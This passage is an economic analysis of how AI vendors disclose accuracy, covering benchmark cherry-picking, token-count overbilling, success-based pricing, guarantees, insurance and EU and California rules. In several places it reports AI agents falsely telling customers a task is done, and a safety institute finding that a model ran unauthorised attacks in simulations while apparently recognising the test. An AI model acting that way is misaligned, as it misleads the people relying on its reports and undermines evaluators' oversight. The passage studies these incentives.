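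Legal duties explain some of this openness. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how the company's practices, including its reporting on models, fit a California law and a European code of practice. But OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, before the law or the code existed, so legal duties can't be the only reason.

Customers probably can't use these documents to put much pressure on companies, because the results are hard to compare. Each company designs its own tests of false reporting, and a rate of 5% on an easy test may be worse than 20% on a hard one. The argument that competition forces sellers to disclose depends on buyers being able to rank the disclosures. A shared test such as OverclaimBench would let a company show that its models are honest, and would make a rival's refusal to take part look suspicious.

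In 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a shared test of factual questions that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines to answer.

The index still combines knowledge and honesty in one score. A model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 25 scores 50, which beats a model that gets 40 right and declines the rest, even though the first model never declines. A buyer who cares about honesty has to check separately how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

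### Scores from the most favourable conditions

A company can mislead buyers with accurate test results. OpenAI's *A new generation of intelligence*, the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The organisation behind the test confirmed that score, but only with a particularly powerful harness, the set of tools through which a model does the task. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model scored 63% with the standard harness. That was still the best result of any publicly released model.

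The announcement warned that its scores were "the maximum at any effort" and put further conditions in footnotes. A customer who missed these could expect the AI to succeed almost every time, when the usual setup succeeds 63% of the time. In the cost model's worked example, an unnoticed failure does $2,000 of harm and the AI is worth trying if its success rate is above 55%, so either figure leads to the same choice. If the harm is $10,000, the threshold is 85%, and a customer who relies on the higher figure will wrongly choose to try the AI.

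The announcement also calls GPT-6 Astra the world's most "aligned" model. OpenAI's safety overview compares it only with the company's own earlier models, which isn't enough to establish a world ranking. Jackson cites a report, published later that month by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the finding may not apply to ordinary use, but it makes OpenAI's claim harder to defend.

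Some of the announcement's figures changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of the page:

| Result | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Advanced mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Advanced mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

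For a few hours, GPT-6 Astra looked more truthful and its lead over Anthropic's model in mathematics looked larger. But other revisions were unfavorable to OpenAI. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test, and OpenAI's older model gained six on a cybersecurity test, which made the new one look like a smaller advance. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. The revisions are too mixed to show that OpenAI was trying to deceive anyone.

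However, customers could not judge the changes. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. With 100 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% is about two errors, which could easily be luck, but with 10,000 it is 220 errors, which luck could not explain.

A company can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each one's score about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, it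 would be about 8 points too high.

Trying several versions and selling the best is ordinary product development, but presenting the winning score as an estimate of how good the model is misleads readers. Testing the winner again on fresh votes would remove the inflation that comes from picking the highest score. If the company stated how many versions it had tried, readers could also correct for the inflation themselves, provided they knew how.

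A company may also publish the score of a model that customers can't use. Meta denied in 2025 that it had done this for Llama 4, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. Forlini notes that high scores help companies win customers and recruit researchers. These benefits don't show how much customers lose by believing the scores.

### Charging for tokens

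A seller who gets paid whether or not the product works has less reason to describe its failures accurately. Cloud providers usually charge per *token*, a word or piece of a word that a language model writes, so the customer pays the same for a useless answer as for a good one of equal length.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to profit from a false report. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" instead, and bill for four tokens rather than two. The customer sees the same word either way. At a price of *r* per token, the provider earns another *r* for each extra token it reports, without generating anything more.

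Requiring the provider to disclose more helps only partly. If it also had to reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next token, an unlikely way of splitting the text into tokens would arouse suspicion, and finding the longest split that still looks plausible is too hard to compute in practice. But Artola Velasco and colleagues found a shortcut that produces plausible splits longer than the original and costs less to run than the extra income it brings. Their paper shows that providers have a financial incentive to overcharge and a workable way to do it, but it doesn't accuse any provider of doing so.

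They propose charging per character, which customers can count for themselves. This removes the provider's reason to lie about token counts, but the provider still earns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one. For the related problem of a provider quietly using a cheaper model than the customer is paying for, they point to work by Saig and colleagues that ties payment to performance.

### Paying only for success

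Suppose a shop receives 1,000 customer enquiries and buys an AI agent to answer them. The seller says the agent solves 80% of them, but it solves only 50%. Each enquiry the agent passes on costs the shop $6 in staff time. The seller charges either $1 per conversation or $1.25 per solved case. If the claim were true, the shop would pay the seller $1,000 either way.

| | As promised | Actual, paid per conversation | Actual, paid per solved case | Actual, with a loose definition of "resolved" |
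|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cases billed | 800 or 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Seller's fee | $1,000 | $1,000 | $625 | $1,000 |
| Staff time | $1,200 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost of abandoned problems | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Shop's total cost | $2,200 | $4,000 | $3,625 | $5,200 |

If the shop pays per conversation, the exaggerated success rate costs it $1,800 more than it expected and costs the seller nothing. If it pays per solved case, the seller loses $375 of its fee, which gives the seller a reason to improve the agent and to avoid enquiries the agent can't solve. The shop still bears most of the extra cost, because its staff have to deal with the failures either way.

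Under the contract in the last column, a case counts as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for a person. Of the 500 customers whose problems remain, 200 ask for one. The other 300 give up or believe a false assurance that the agent has fixed the problem. The seller can therefore bill for 800 cases, and the shop's records show the 80% success rate it was promised. If each abandoned problem later costs the shop $10 in repeat calls and lost business, its total cost is $5,200, more than under either of the other contracts.

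Under the loose definition, the seller therefore recovers the lost $375. It also earns money when an agent gives a customer a false assurance, whereas it would have earned nothing if the agent had admitted failure and sent the customer to the staff. The shop may not find out for months, since the $1,000 fee and the $1,200 for staff match its original budget.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began charging $0.99 for each case that its agent Fin resolved. Its published definition counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for further help.

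Silence can arguably be counted as success, because satisfied customers often close the window without replying. If only 40% of them confirmed that their problem was solved, the seller in the example would be paid for 200 of its 500 successes and would have to charge about $3.13 per confirmed case to earn the same $625. A better contract might count silence as success provisionally and have the shop check a random sample. If the shop followed up 50 of the 800 supposedly resolved cases, it should find about 19 failures and could reduce the bill in proportion. The estimated failure rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the parties might prefer to check more cases.

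### Refunds, guarantees and insurance

A refund or performance guarantee can cost the seller more than the fee it charged. Suppose two companies charge $50 for a job that costs them $5, and both promise to pay $100 if the system fails. One system succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%. If customers claim for every failure, the better company earns an average of $45 − $10 = $35 per job, while the weaker one loses $60 − $45 = $15. The weaker company can't afford to offer the same guarantee, so the promise is evidence of quality. Grossman's work on warranties relied on the same idea.

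The evidence gets weaker when customers miss failures or don't bother to claim. If they claim for a share *f* of failures, a company with success rate *p* and a margin of $45 earns

45 − (1 − *p*)*fR*

per job, where *R* is the payment promised for each failure. At *f* = 0.5, the weaker company makes $15 a job and can offer the guarantee after all. To keep it out, *R* has to exceed $150. If customers claim for only a fifth of failures, *R* has to exceed $375, more than seven times the price of the job.

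Few sellers are likely to promise that much, and many refunds are limited to the price. A $50 refund makes little difference when a failure does $2,000 of harm. A promise is also worthless if the company has no money to honour it, as customers of Air AI discovered.

Insurance can solve that last problem, because an insurer pays when the seller can't. The insurer is also an outsider with its own money at stake, so it has good reason to test a system before quoting a premium. With *f* at 0.5 and *R* at $150, the expected payout per job is $7.50 for the better system and $45 for the weaker one. If the insurer charges every seller the same premium, companies with bad systems gain most from buying cover, and the insurer bears the losses caused by their exaggerations. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a seller changed the underlying model, which happens several times a year for most AI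 products.

### Duties to state accuracy and limits

The law requires companies to disclose some information whether or not doing so is profitable, but the new rules for the largest AI developers mostly concern disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with that law, covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These rules don't require developers to publish how often an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job.

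The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, along with the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could reduce it. An employer buying a system to screen job applicants could then ask whether the seller had tested it on applicants like its own. A seller that stated an accuracy figure without evidence would be breaking the law even if nobody had yet suffered a loss.

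These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

Most of the tools that produced the losses described so far would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. The risk of expensive bad advice is not enough to put coding agents, business advisers or research tools for private law firms on the high-risk list. The Act does require makers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. Users of those products benefit only if the companies pass the information on.

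### Why customers stay or leave

If dishonesty drove customers away, AI companies' records should show customers leaving after they discover false claims. The public evidence on switching around GPT-6.1 Astra is anecdotal. Jackson reports that some users promised to move to Anthropic's models, but they were reacting to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, not to a false report from the model. They may not have followed through, but if enough of them did, OpenAI would have lost business by withholding a deceptive model.

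Sales figures can't show whether overpromising is profitable either, because customers also care about ability and price. Suppose, in the cost model's worked example, that one system succeeds 85% of the time but its users notice only half of its failures, while another succeeds 60% of the time and reports every failure. Trying the first costs about $228 on average, and trying the second costs $240. A fully informed customer would choose the first system even though it is less honest, so its sales wouldn't show whether customers had been misled by its claims.

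Customers may stay with a system out of habit even when another would serve them better. A company whose staff have built their routines around one coding agent may tolerate many false reports before paying to retrain them on another. A cancellation can be just as hard to interpret, because a customer who leaves after a false report may already have been planning to switch to a cheaper product.

The companies could directly measure how more honest reports affect cancellations. OpenAI already has instructions that make its models mention obstacles more often, and it could add them for a random half of the customers who don't have them. Suppose 5% of customers cancel each month and honest reports reduce this to 4.5%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 28,000 customers in each group, which is far more than an academic experiment could recruit but not many for OpenAI. The trial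 would have to run for a long time, because more honest reports might increase cancellations in the first weeks, when customers start hearing about failures they used to miss.
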